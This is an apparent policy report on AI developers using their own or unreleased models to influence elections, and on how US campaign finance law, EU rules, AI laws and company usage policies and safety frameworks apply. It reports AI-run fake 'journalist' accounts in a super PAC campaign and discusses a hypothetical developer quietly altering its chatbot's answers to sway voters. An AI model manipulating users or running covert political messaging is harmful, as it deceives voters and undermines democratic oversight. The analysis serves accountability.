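TikTok's attempt to influence Congress through its app went badly. In March 2024, as the House considered a bill to force the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, TikTok showed many American users a full-screen message asking them to call their representative. The app asked for a postcode and offered to place the call. Congressional offices received a flood of calls, some from teenagers. A House committee approved the bill unanimously the same day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 six days later.

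The calls show that an app can get large numbers of people to act within hours, but not that this changes votes in Congress. Several members took the calls as proof of the power that worried them. Campaigning this visibly gives a company's opponents an argument against it, whereas subtly altering a chatbot's answers about a ballot measure would not, at least until somebody noticed.

### Developers' own models

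The documented political activity of AI developers and their executives is mainly funding and advocacy. Transformer and Obsolete investigated Leading the Future and described donors, vendors, influencers and fake accounts. The AI "journalists" are the closest case to a developer using its own model for a campaign, but Obsolete didn't identify the model behind them, and Leading the Future said that a vendor had chosen the platform. Neither publication described OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer running its own model, released or unreleased, for a campaign.

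This is weak evidence that no developer did so. Both accounts cover funding and covert messaging, and a reporter who follows money would probably miss a tool that nobody paid for. The filings wouldn't reveal it either, because they record a payee, an amount and a short description of the purpose. In January 2026, for example, Leading the Future paid one firm $27,818.75 for "strategy consulting / management consulting / legal fees". The entry would be the same if the firm's staff had used a chatbot, or an unreleased model that a friend at a developer ran for them.

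A developer's use of an unreleased model to influence an election remains possible but undocumented. The usual sources on campaigns are poorly suited to detecting it, and probably only the developer's logs or an employee who spoke up could settle whether it had happened.

### Money, platforms and exclusive models compared

| | Money | An owned platform | An exclusive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Amounts and candidates; often not the original donors | The message, but perhaps not who else received it | The finished mailer or chat, but not the model that made it |
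| Price to the company | Millions for one contested primary | Little beyond annoyed users | Little, once the model exists |
| Can rivals match it? | Yes, if they are rich | Only with a similar platform | Not until a comparable model is on sale |

Money is the easiest of the three to trace, though the records have gaps. The committee Building the Future began advertising in mid-October, and Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows that it spent $2.51 million supporting Graham. The same page has funding data only up to 30 September, when the committee had raised nothing, so outsiders could see whom it supported before they could see who had paid.

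A company can reach people cheaply on a platform it owns because it already has the audience. Chen and colleagues used a price of 5 cents a view for YouTube advertisements, and at that price 60 million contacts would cost about $3 million. Facebook could show its own message to that many people in a day at almost no extra cost. An exclusive model saves a campaign only a few cents per conversation, so its value has to come from better persuasion or targeting.

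Rivals can respond to political spending more easily than it might seem. Public First started after Leading the Future and still outspent it in the one race where they directly opposed each other. It could do so because another wealthy AI company supported it, whereas a union and two environmental groups would have had more trouble raising $19 million.

No one else could have bought the access Uber had to its riders, but opponents could still reach the same people by television, mail or text. Similarly, if a developer keeps a model to itself, the union can still reach those voters with a public one. Opponents would have the most trouble against a developer with all three advantages, which could pay for the mailing, write it with the newest model and answer voters' follow-up questions through its own chatbot. They would see the cost of the mailing in the campaign's filings but would have to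 guess how the developer had used its model and chatbot.

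## What election law and AI law already require

United States election law puts few limits on what a company may tell voters but strictly limits what it may give a candidate. These rules are the same whether the company writes its adverts by hand or with an unreleased model. American AI laws deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so neither they nor election law covers most of what a developer might do in a campaign against a ballot measure. European Union law comes closer to covering such a campaign.

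### Speaking to voters, and giving to candidates

The main case on ballot measures is *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had barred companies from spending money on referendums that didn't materially affect their business, and a group of banks and companies wanted to oppose a graduated income tax. The Supreme Court struck the law down 5–4. The majority reasoned that the value of speech to voters doesn't depend on whether a company or a person is speaking, and that a referendum has no candidate for a company to corrupt. Even the old Massachusetts law would have allowed the policy team in the opening example to campaign, because compulsory audits plainly affect a developer's business.

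The majority said it would have considered evidence that corporate advocacy threatened to undermine the democratic process, but Massachusetts had presented none. A state that wanted to restrict AI campaigning on this ground would need evidence that unreleased models swing referendums, and no experiment has yet compared an unreleased model with the best public one.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that companies may make unlimited independent expenditures for or against candidates, but it upheld the requirement to disclose that spending. A federal appeals court then allowed unlimited donations to groups that make only independent expenditures, which led to super PACs.

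Companies may not contribute to federal candidates or parties. The ban covers services and anything else of value, so a developer that gave a Senate campaign twelve model-written fundraising emails would break the law even if they were worth only $200.

| Who gets the developer's help | Is it legal in the United States? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the company campaigns on a ballot measure itself | Yes, without limit | State filings, which vary |
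| A ballot-measure committee | Yes, without limit | State filings |
| Nobody: the company supports a federal candidate independently | Yes, without limit | Reports of independent expenditures |
| A super PAC | Yes, unless the company is a federal contractor | The super PAC's report of an in-kind contribution |
| A federal candidate or party | No, unless they pay the usual price | The campaign's report of its payment |

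Several AI companies sell to the federal government, and federal contractors may not give to federal political committees. The FEC has fined a construction company for giving to a super PAC. Giving a super PAC free use of a model could therefore be legal for one developer but illegal for its competitor, depending on which company within a corporate group holds the contract.

Federal rules also bar foreign nationals who aren't permanent residents from taking part in a company's decisions about election spending. Many AI researchers are in the United States on work visas, and a company could break these rules if one of them helped decide which candidates its model should support.

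### Coordination with a candidate

A company's spending on a candidate is legal only if the company doesn't plan it with the candidate. *What is a "coordinated communication"?*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the detailed test. An advert is coordinated if someone other than the candidate pays for it, if its content falls into a listed category, such as a public message urging people to vote for the candidate, and if the two sides have dealt with each other in one of several ways. A request from the candidate or a substantial discussion of the campaign's plans meets this last condition. Payment for a coordinated advert counts as a contribution to the candidate, which a company may not make.

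A developer that sells chatbots to campaigns could meet this test by accident. Suppose a senator's campaign uses the developer's product in September to plan its advertising. In October a super PAC hires the developer, whose staff use what they learned from the campaign's chats to write the PAC's adverts. The "common vendor" rule covers a supplier that has worked for the candidate in the previous 120 days and then uses or passes on information about the campaign's plans. The supplier must have provided a service listed in the rule, such as polling, choosing audiences or developing a message. It is unclear whether a chatbot subscription counts.

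Suppliers can protect themselves with a firewall, a written policy meant to stop information from passing between the staff who serve the two clients. The eCFR text covers employees and consultants. If the developer further trained a model on the senator's chats, the model could get information past the firewall without any employee passing it on. The protection lapses if specific information shows that the campaign's plans got through, but someone would first have to find that information inside the model.

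Door-to-door work is a large exception. In 2024 a Texas political committee asked whether it could consult federal candidates about a paid canvass, and the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024) allowed it. Anyone in materially the same position may rely on the opinion. The commission reasoned that a canvassing script, unlike a television advert or a mass mailing, isn't a "public communication", so it can't be a coordinated communication. On this reasoning, a super PAC could plan a canvass with a candidate and have an unreleased model write the scripts without making a contribution to the candidate. But if the committee gives the candidate the voter data that canvassers collect for less than it is worth, it makes an in-kind contribution.

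Part of this reasoning might extend to chatbots. In the commission's view, political advertising typically means paying to reach an audience that somebody else built, on a platform that somebody else controls. A developer with its own chatbot built the audience and controls the platform. A lawyer could therefore argue that the chatbot's praise for a candidate isn't advertising in this sense, even if the candidate helped plan it. The analogy is loose, though, because the commission also stressed that canvassing involves people talking face to face, and its opinion protects only activity that matches, in every important respect, the canvassing it considered.

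The opinion may not last. Two campaign-finance groups asked a federal court in Washington to set it aside on 6 May 2026, according to CREW (2026), one of the two. Campaign Legal Center, the other plaintiff, argues in *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing* that goods and services bought in coordination with a campaign are contributions under the statute, whatever form they take. It also points to Turning Point Action, a nonprofit that publicly acknowledged coordinating with Donald Trump's 2024 campaign but reported to the FEC none of the more than $100 million its door-knocking operation cost.

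### The 2026 ruling on party spending

The Supreme Court removed another limit on 30 June 2026, when it held in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* that Congress may not cap what a political party spends in coordination with its own candidates. The ruling overturned a 2001 decision that had upheld the caps.

The ruling doesn't let a developer give more. It doesn't change the limits on corporate PACs, the separate committees through which companies may collect employees' donations, or the rules on what companies may give to outside groups, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). But a party can now buy an AI system at the usual price and run it for all its candidates without a spending cap. If a developer sold early access to only one party, the sale could be legal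 and still give that party a large advantage.

According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court recognises only one legitimate reason for restricting campaign finance, which is to prevent corruption or its appearance, and it counts only the exchange of a contribution for an official act as corruption. It has rejected "undue influence" as a reason. A law that restricted campaign spending to stop a developer from gaining illegitimate power through persuasion would probably fail, because that is a concern about undue influence. The Court did rely on disclosure rules as a good way to stop donors from getting round the remaining limits.

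### The price of a model that has no price

A political committee has to report the value of any goods or services a company gives it. Under the eCFR's *Gift, subscription, loan, advance or deposit of money*, that value is the "usual and normal charge" minus whatever the committee paid. If an agency normally charges $10,000 for a set of adverts and bills the committee $2,000, the agency has contributed $8,000. For goods, the usual charge is the price in the market where the committee would ordinarily have bought them. For services, it is the going hourly or piecework rate. According to FindLaw, the gift is valued as of the date the committee receives it.

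An unreleased model has no market price because nobody can buy it, but it can still have legal value. In 1996 the FEC found that CompuServe, an early online service, would make an illegal contribution if it gave political committees free accounts it normally sold. In 2004 the FEC let the events site Meetup offer its basic service free because everyone could use it for free.

The closest precedent for an unreleased product is Google's test of a new spam filter in 2022. Google wanted to let candidates' and parties' bulk emails skip Gmail's usual filtering, free of charge, and to see how users reacted. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022) approved the plan for three main reasons:

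- Google already gave spam filtering to all its users at no cost.
- The test was open to both parties on equal terms.
- Google had commercial reasons for it, such as learning how to improve the product.

The FEC had accepted similar reasons in *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018), which let Microsoft give campaigns extra account security. Microsoft wanted to protect its reputation and collect data on attacks, and it offered the service on a non-partisan basis. Goodwill alone would not have been enough.

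A developer that lent its newest model to one side would fail these tests, because it would have a political motive and turn away the other side. A free trial for every campaign would be a harder case. The developer could say it wanted to test the model with demanding users. But in the Google opinion, the commission assumed that Google would never charge for the filter, and warned that Google couldn't rely on the opinion if it did. Developers nearly always charge for a new model once they release it. The Google decision was also contested. A rejected draft, the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2022-14, Draft B* (2022), would have treated Google's trial as an illegal corporate contribution.

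Election law has a rule for valuing early access to opinion polls. A committee that receives someone else's poll 16 to 60 days after the first recipient got it reports half the poll's value. It reports 5% if it receives the poll after 61 to 180 days, and nothing after that. An exclusive model also loses value over time, as competitors catch up. The FEC has no such scale for AI, and one would still need a starting price.

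### Adverts for a super PAC

Suppose three of the developer's employees spend two weeks working for a super PAC that supports candidates who oppose audit rules. They use the unreleased model to write 200 adverts, test them on 10,000 paid survey participants and give the super PAC the best five without charging for any of the work.

The gift is legal if the company isn't a federal contractor and the work stays independent of the candidates. A note in the FEC opinion on Google confirms that companies may contribute to committees that make only independent expenditures. The main remaining duty is to report the gift at the right value.

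Suppose the employees' 240 hours are worth $150 each, or $36,000 in total, and the survey costs $30,000. The model's share depends on how its use is valued. If each employee uses $600 of computing a day, roughly the median OpenAI researcher's use at customer prices, their combined use over ten working days comes to $18,000.

| Way of valuing the work | Assumption | Total gift |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the best public model | $18,000 of computing, plus staff and survey | $84,000 |
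| Price at the model's later release | Five times as high, so $90,000 of computing, plus staff and survey | $156,000 |
| An agency's fee for the finished adverts | $10,000 for each of five adverts, plus survey | $80,000 |

The price at release is the most realistic measure of the model's value, but nobody knows that price on the valuation date, when the super PAC receives the adverts. The agency's fee fits the rule on services best, since the super PAC receives finished adverts and never uses the model. But using the fee leaves the model out of the filing, which would look the same if human copywriters had done the work.

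The choice of valuation method hardly matters for disclosure. The press put Leading the Future's total spending at more than $54 million, and the highest figure in the table is less than 0.3% of that. Under the rule, a gift is worth what it would cost to buy, which includes the price of computing but not the benefit of exclusive access to the model. The value would matter much more if the adverts went to a candidate, because any contribution above zero would be illegal.

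Employees may also volunteer. The FEC's *Support to nonconnected PACs from corporations and labor organizations* allows them occasional use of company facilities if the company's own rules permit it, and counts up to one hour a week or four hours a month as occasional. A founder who spent one long evening planning a campaign with the unreleased model might stay within those hours. But anyone who uses company facilities to produce campaign materials has to reimburse the company at the usual and normal charge, which is hard to determine for a model that has no price. The guidance covers independent committees in general. For a super PAC, unreimbursed use would probably be a gift to report, not an illegal contribution.

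### A regulator without a quorum

A developer couldn't have got an official answer to any of these questions in 2026, because the FEC needs four commissioners to issue an advisory opinion or approve enforcement and has had only two in recent months. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported on 2 December that a Senate committee had sent two Republican nominees to the full chamber, whose confirmation would restore the quorum.

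In July, two members of Congress asked the Federal Election Commission and two government departments to help stop chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterms. According to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), Commissioner Shana Broussard replied that the agency "cannot proceed". It also couldn't open investigations or issue fines, and its backlog of cases had doubled in a year to 307. Greenwood notes that nearly a third of those cases are close to the five-year limit for bringing a case.

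The law stays in force in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases and that a new quorum could act on older violations. A careful company still has reason to comply, but a less careful one could reasonably expect that nobody would question a low valuation until long after the election.

### California's rules on staff time

Federal campaign finance law mostly leaves ballot measures to the states. California requires committees to describe the non-monetary contributions they receive and report their fair market value. A company that gives $10,000 or more in a year must file its own reports as a major donor. The state can't cap these contributions, because the Supreme Court struck down Berkeley's limit on donations to ballot-measure committees in 1981.

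If a committee described the service as "voter analysis and drafting with an unreleased AI model," its opponents would learn more than they could from any dollar figure. But a vaguer description, such as "consulting services," might also be accepted.

Fair market value would also leave out most of the advantage here. In the earlier example of a close ballot measure with 10 million votes cast, a mailing written with a model a tenth better than the public ones switched about 20,000 more votes. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs about $74. At that price, getting the extra votes another way would cost about $1.5 million, while the computing needed to write the mailers might cost a few thousand dollars.

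California regulates staff time in more detail than other parts of an in-house campaign. Under *Payments for Personal Services as Contributions and Expenditures*, a regulation of the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, an employee's pay counts as the employer's political spending if the employee does political work for more than 10% of their paid time in a month. The employer must have requested or directed the work, or released the employee from normal duties to do it. Work is political if its purpose is to influence voters. Volunteers' own services don't count as contributions.

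For someone who works 160 hours a month, the threshold is 16 hours. If four members of the policy team each needed 40 hours to run their part of the campaign without AI, the company would have to report their pay for political work. If the model let them do the same work in 15 hours each, the company would report none of their pay.

The rule made sense when campaign work took time roughly in proportion to its size. That is no longer true with a capable model, whether it is public or unreleased. Printing and postage would still appear in the filings, and they are most of the cost of a mail campaign.

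### European rules on political advertising

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, is much broader than American law. Its definition of political advertising covers preparing a message as well as publishing it, and in-house work as well as paid services. The message must come from a political actor or be designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. The policy team's mailers would count, and so would a radio advert about licensing rules, even if no vote were approaching.

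Most of the duties fall on the firms that sell or publish the advertising. They have to label each advert and provide a notice with the sponsor's name, the amount spent and the vote it concerns. A sponsor that used its own staff and model would still need a firm to print, post or broadcast the result, and that firm would have to collect this information. The notice doesn't have to identify the model that wrote the text.

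The rules on targeting are stricter. An online political advert may use personal data to choose its audience only if the organisation collected the data directly from the person and the person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or health is illegal. The organisation must also keep records, assess the risks each year and tell viewers whether it used an AI system to target the advert. A developer couldn't search its users' chats for persuadable voters unless those users had agreed to that specific use, and even then it couldn't use what they revealed about their politics. These rules cover only online adverts, so letters matched to households fall under general data-protection law.

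Another rule applies in the last three months before a vote, when firms may not sell political advertising services to sponsors based outside the EU or under foreign control. An American developer couldn't buy adverts for a referendum in Ireland in that period, even through an Irish subsidiary, but a French developer under European ownership could. The rule doesn't stop a foreign developer from using its own chatbot to argue for one side, because the developer doesn't need to buy advertising to do that.

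### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act does cover the tool. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence the outcome of an election or referendum or the way people vote. Systems whose output voters never see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign's logistics, are excluded. A chatbot that argues with voters about the audit measure would therefore be high-risk, but a tool that summarises polling for the policy team would not. Mailers that a model drafts and a person edits are a borderline case.

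A general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because someone could campaign with it. But if the policy team built a campaign tool on top of the model, the developer would be supplying a system for campaigning, and the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use. The Act's exception for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks doesn't extend to systems that profile individuals, so a tool that matched messages to particular voters couldn't rely on it.

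A company whose AI system is classified as high-risk must manage risks, keep logs, ensure human oversight and register the system. The company mostly checks its own compliance, without an outside reviewer.

The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Research that tests a model's persuasive messages on paid volunteers is probably exempt. Sending the same messages to voters during a campaign wouldn't be, even if the developer called it a test of persuasion.

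None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027, so they will not cover national elections held before then.

Developers of the largest models have other duties, which they can meet by following the EU's Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists the four risks that signatories must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as a model making it easier to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. This is the only AI rule covered here that makes developers examine their models' persuasive ability.

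OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta hasn't, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Signatories should also give outside evaluators adequate time with a model before release, and the code recommends at least twenty business days. An evaluator could therefore learn how persuasive a model was before the public could use it. But the code concerns what a model could do in general, so a developer could pass the assessment and use the model to write an honest mailer the next day without having to report it to anyone.

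### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 applies to internal use of AI models as well as public release. It requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves elections out. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

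- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Defeating an audit measure does none of these things, even if the public later loses billions because the audits never happened. Losing a law isn't property damage, and the policy team supervises the model throughout. The state also keeps these summaries out of public records, so voters wouldn't see a developer's political use of a model even if the developer included it in a summary.

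New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and to publish more detailed safety frameworks. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar, and RAISE's list of catastrophic harms doesn't cover elections either. The EU code also calls for reports on internal use, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Of the three, only the code would give a developer a reason to discuss persuasion in those reports.

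Employees are somewhat better protected. SB 53 protects staff who work on risk and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of a state or federal statute or regulation. An engineer who told the authorities that the company had secretly written adverts for a Senate candidate would be protected, because the adverts would be an illegal contribution. But the engineer might have no protection for telling a journalist that the company had legally used its unreleased model against a ballot measure.

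### What a state could require

A state could try to close the gap by requiring developers to get approval before using an unreleased model in a campaign. US courts would almost certainly strike down such a law, at least for honest messages, because they are very suspicious of any rule that makes people ask permission to speak. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's requirement that people get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause, although the permit was free and the village refused nobody. In *Citizens United*, the majority objected that the FEC's rules were so complicated that cautious speakers in effect had to ask for permission.

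The state would also need a strong reason for treating political use differently from other uses. Preventing corruption wouldn't qualify for a ballot measure, because there is no candidate to corrupt. Giving the union a fairer chance wouldn't qualify either, since the Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's voices relatively stronger. That rules out the most natural argument for review, that opponents can't get the same tool.

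A ban on using a model to tailor political messages looks much like the Vermont law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which the Supreme Court treated as a restriction on speech. That law stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. A state might argue that it was regulating software rather than speech, but the Court rejected a similar argument in *Sorrell*. Rules against deception are legally safer, though courts may still block them. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it probably violated the First Amendment.

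Disclosure rules have the best chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court upheld them by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*, and the justices in *Bellotti* thought that a state might require companies to identify themselves in their adverts. A law requiring campaign committees to report the AI services they receive from a developer, and whether the model was on sale at the time, would resemble existing reporting rules. Courts would still ask why voters need the information, and they have protected individuals who distribute anonymous political leaflets.

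A state could also require developers, on safety grounds, to log all internal use of their most capable models. The logs would then include political work. Because such a law wouldn't single out political speech, it would be easier to defend than a review of campaign material, though that defense would weaken if officials searched the logs for political work.

None of these limits applies to a company that restricts itself, because the First Amendment constrains governments, not private employers. A developer may forbid its policy team to use an unreleased model, or require the team to ask the board first. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, but a rule about who may use company systems should be compatible with that law as long as it treats every cause alike and leaves staff free to campaign with their own tools.

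Courts can also hold a company to some of its promises about speech. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect two newspapers from being sued for naming a source after promising not to. The newspapers had chosen the restriction themselves, and a developer that promised a partner or an employee by contract to review political uses would be in a similar position.

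SB 53 may offer another route, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and sets a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer wrote a review of political uses into its framework, the state could try to enforce it, though the company might argue that the law covers only commitments about catastrophic risk. The developer could also remove the review, since SB 53 lets a company amend its framework and gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company that dropped its review on 10 October could wait until 9 November to tell the public, six days after a vote on 3 November.

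## What AI developers' own rules say

The First Amendment leaves developers free to limit their own campaigning, and several have published rules about AI and elections. These rules are mainly in usage policies, but safety frameworks and documents describing how a model should behave are also relevant to political use. Few of these rules clearly cover the policy team in the opening example, which works for the developer and uses an unreleased model.

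### OpenAI's ban on scaled campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". On its help page for campaigns, OpenAI defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This is narrower than a literal reading of the ban, which would stop a volunteer from using ChatGPT to tidy up a speech.

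OpenAI allows campaigns to use its products for office work and to brainstorm slogans that a person will deliver. It prohibits using them to mass-produce emails or texts, run a chatbot that talks to voters, or decide which voter should get which message. Human review doesn't exempt messages tailored to a group, so a customer who had ChatGPT write forty mailers for different types of household would break the rule even after reading every one.

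It is less clear whether the rules cover issue advertising. A radio spot about licensing rules supports no candidate, party or ballot measure, so it may fall outside the definition of campaigning. OpenAI also bans lobbying, but the help page doesn't define the term.

OpenAI says it set the limits to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the ban as a policy for while campaigns, companies and policymakers are still working out norms. The company also refuses political ads on its platform for this election cycle.

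That reason applies at least as strongly to an unreleased model, because the public has had no time to adapt to it. OpenAI could reply that it is worried about thousands of customers automating their campaigns at once, and that one company's forty mailers wouldn't have the same effect. But its ban covers every customer, however small, so a union with a single ballot campaign couldn't use that argument.

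### Anthropic's narrower rules

In June 2024, Anthropic also had a broad ban on customers using its models to solicit votes, money or public support for a political entity, or to lobby officials. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced this with a narrower rule from September 2025, after users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rule still prohibited deception, disruption of elections and voter targeting.

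Anthropic has since dropped its general ban on targeting too. It announced the revised policy on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and the policy took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections. The old ban could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides, according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). It could also have blocked ballot cure notices, which tell voters how to fix a mistake on a ballot they have already returned. The policy still bans deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026).

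Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now deals mainly with deception. Customers may not hide who sponsors a political message, run fake accounts or news sites, or spread false claims about candidates and voting. They also may not plant misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to find. The vendor behind the fake "Doomers are dumb" account would have broken these rules if it had used Claude to run the account. The policy allows a campaign that identifies itself as the sponsor and tells the truth to do much of what OpenAI forbids.

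The table applies both companies' rules to tasks from the opening example and similar ones. It treats anything that Anthropic doesn't prohibit as allowed.

| Task | OpenAI's customers | Anthropic's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Study past ballot campaigns and summarise polls | Allowed | Allowed |
| Draft forty mailers for different types of household | Banned | Allowed if truthful and openly sponsored |
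| Choose which household gets which mailer | Banned | Allowed since 12 November 2026, within the rules on privacy and deception |
| Run a chatbot that argues with voters | Banned | Allowed if it tells voters that it is AI |

The difference affects how unfair it would be for a developer to campaign with its own unreleased model. Opponents of an Anthropic campaign could use the newest public Claude for the same work, so the company's advantage would be its head start. Opponents of an OpenAI campaign wouldn't be allowed to mass-produce mailers with ChatGPT or any other OpenAI service, although they could use another developer's model or one of OpenAI's downloadable models.

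Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates how often customers break the company's election rules, based on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the election rules, which would be five in a sample of that size. This suggests that abuse is rare, but Anthropic used its own tool to classify the conversations, and a campaign could use a single conversation to write a mailer for a million households. The figures also don't cover staff use of internal models.

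### Google, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have published less about AI and elections. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared their statements in June. Google's elections page relied on its policies for search, advertising and YouTube, and didn't discuss what stops people from making deceptive material with Gemini. Meta described its labels for AI-made advertising and its work against covert influence campaigns, but gave no information about safeguards in its chatbot, Meta AI.

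Meta bans the "creation or promotion of disinformation" in its terms for Llama, a family of models that people can download. It can't easily enforce the ban because it doesn't see what a campaign does with a model on the campaign's own computers. Bernard found no clear elections policy at xAI and cites a *San Francisco Standard* report that xAI's chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

A company's rules for customers also don't show how active the company itself is in politics. The AI search company Perplexity prohibits using its product for political campaigns, according to Bernard, and it gave $100,000 to Leading the Future. The donation doesn't violate the policy, which covers use of the product, but someone who read only the policy might think Perplexity stayed out of elections.

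### Whether these rules cover the developer's staff

OpenAI's list of prohibitions begins, "Your use of OpenAI services must follow these Usage Policies". According to the help page, the campaign restrictions "apply to all users, not only official campaigns or registered advocacy organizations". An employee who logs in to ChatGPT at home to write campaign emails is presumably a user. It is much harder to describe OpenAI's policy team as users of a service when they run an unreleased model on the company's internal systems.

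Anthropic's policy covers "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic’s products or services". "Anyone" could include employees, although Anthropic's examples are app users, developers, businesses and customers of cloud providers. The phrase "products or services" is a bigger obstacle to applying the policy to unreleased models, because a model that nobody can buy isn't yet a product in the ordinary sense. Neither policy mentions staff or unreleased models. The companies may have unpublished internal rules on political use, but OpenAI's election statement doesn't mention any. OpenAI's earlier statement on super PACs was about donations and employees' own time.

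The usual penalty would also make little sense for the company's own staff. Anthropic's Safeguards Team can warn users or suspend their access, and OpenAI can revoke access for people who break its rules. But a safety team could hardly suspend the policy team for a campaign the chief executive had approved. The union probably couldn't sue either, because a usage policy is an agreement between the company and its customers.

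OpenAI can also grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" for uses it considers beneficial to society, and the policy does not commit the company to publishing them. The policy's example concerns national security, and a political exception would be hard to defend in public. But a company could approve one for a friendly ballot committee without the committee's opponents finding out.

Special access can also help protect elections without favouring a side. OpenAI, for example, has offered voting machine makers and state election authorities free access to models for cyber defence.

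### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Unlike usage policies, safety frameworks apply to the developer itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion among the dangers it covered until April 2025. Under the revised version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Public opinion usually changes gradually, so persuasion does not fit the last condition well.

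*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and watching for misuse after release. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called downgrading persuasion risk a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought OpenAI had ignored how dangerous persuasion could be for children or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as their models came close to posing them.

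An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision because they thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and its harms were vaguer than those of a chemical attack. The first point is now weaker, because researchers have since measured the persuasive effect of many models in large experiments, and Google DeepMind has published a method for testing its own. The second point is still partly right. A model that gets more people to vote might be good for democracy, and evaluators can't tell that apart from harmful influence using a test score.

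The safeguards that replaced the tests protect the public from misuse by customers, and they start when a model is released. The policy team isn't a customer and its model hasn't been released, so neither the tests nor the safeguards now cover in-house use.

The old framework wouldn't have prevented such use either. OpenAI had promised not to release a model that it rated above medium risk, so a dangerously persuasive model would have stayed inside the company, where the policy team might have been able to use it. People at OpenAI would at least have learned from the tests how persuasive the model was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which would include a model post-trained for persuasion.

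In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Of the twelve frameworks that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers, only those of Google DeepMind and the chip company NVIDIA included manipulation as of December 2025. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI did not, though some companies have revised their frameworks since. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI must assess harmful manipulation under the European code of practice that they signed.

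A ballot campaign with honest mailers would almost certainly stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. METR describes the danger as "malicious actors" using a model for large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, which assumes that the threat comes from outside the developer. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision introduced safety reviews before some large internal deployments, but it based those reviews on a model's ability to speed up AI research. A very manipulative model could therefore need a review before its release to customers but not before the company's own policy team used it.

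### What the models should refuse

Developers also write down how their models should behave and train them accordingly. OpenAI cites a principle in its document, the Model Spec, that ChatGPT should be objective by default and shouldn't manipulate users or hide facts to "nudge them in a particular direction". OpenAI would break this principle if it quietly altered ChatGPT to argue against the audit measure. But the principle concerns people who talk to the model, not people who read a leaflet written with it.

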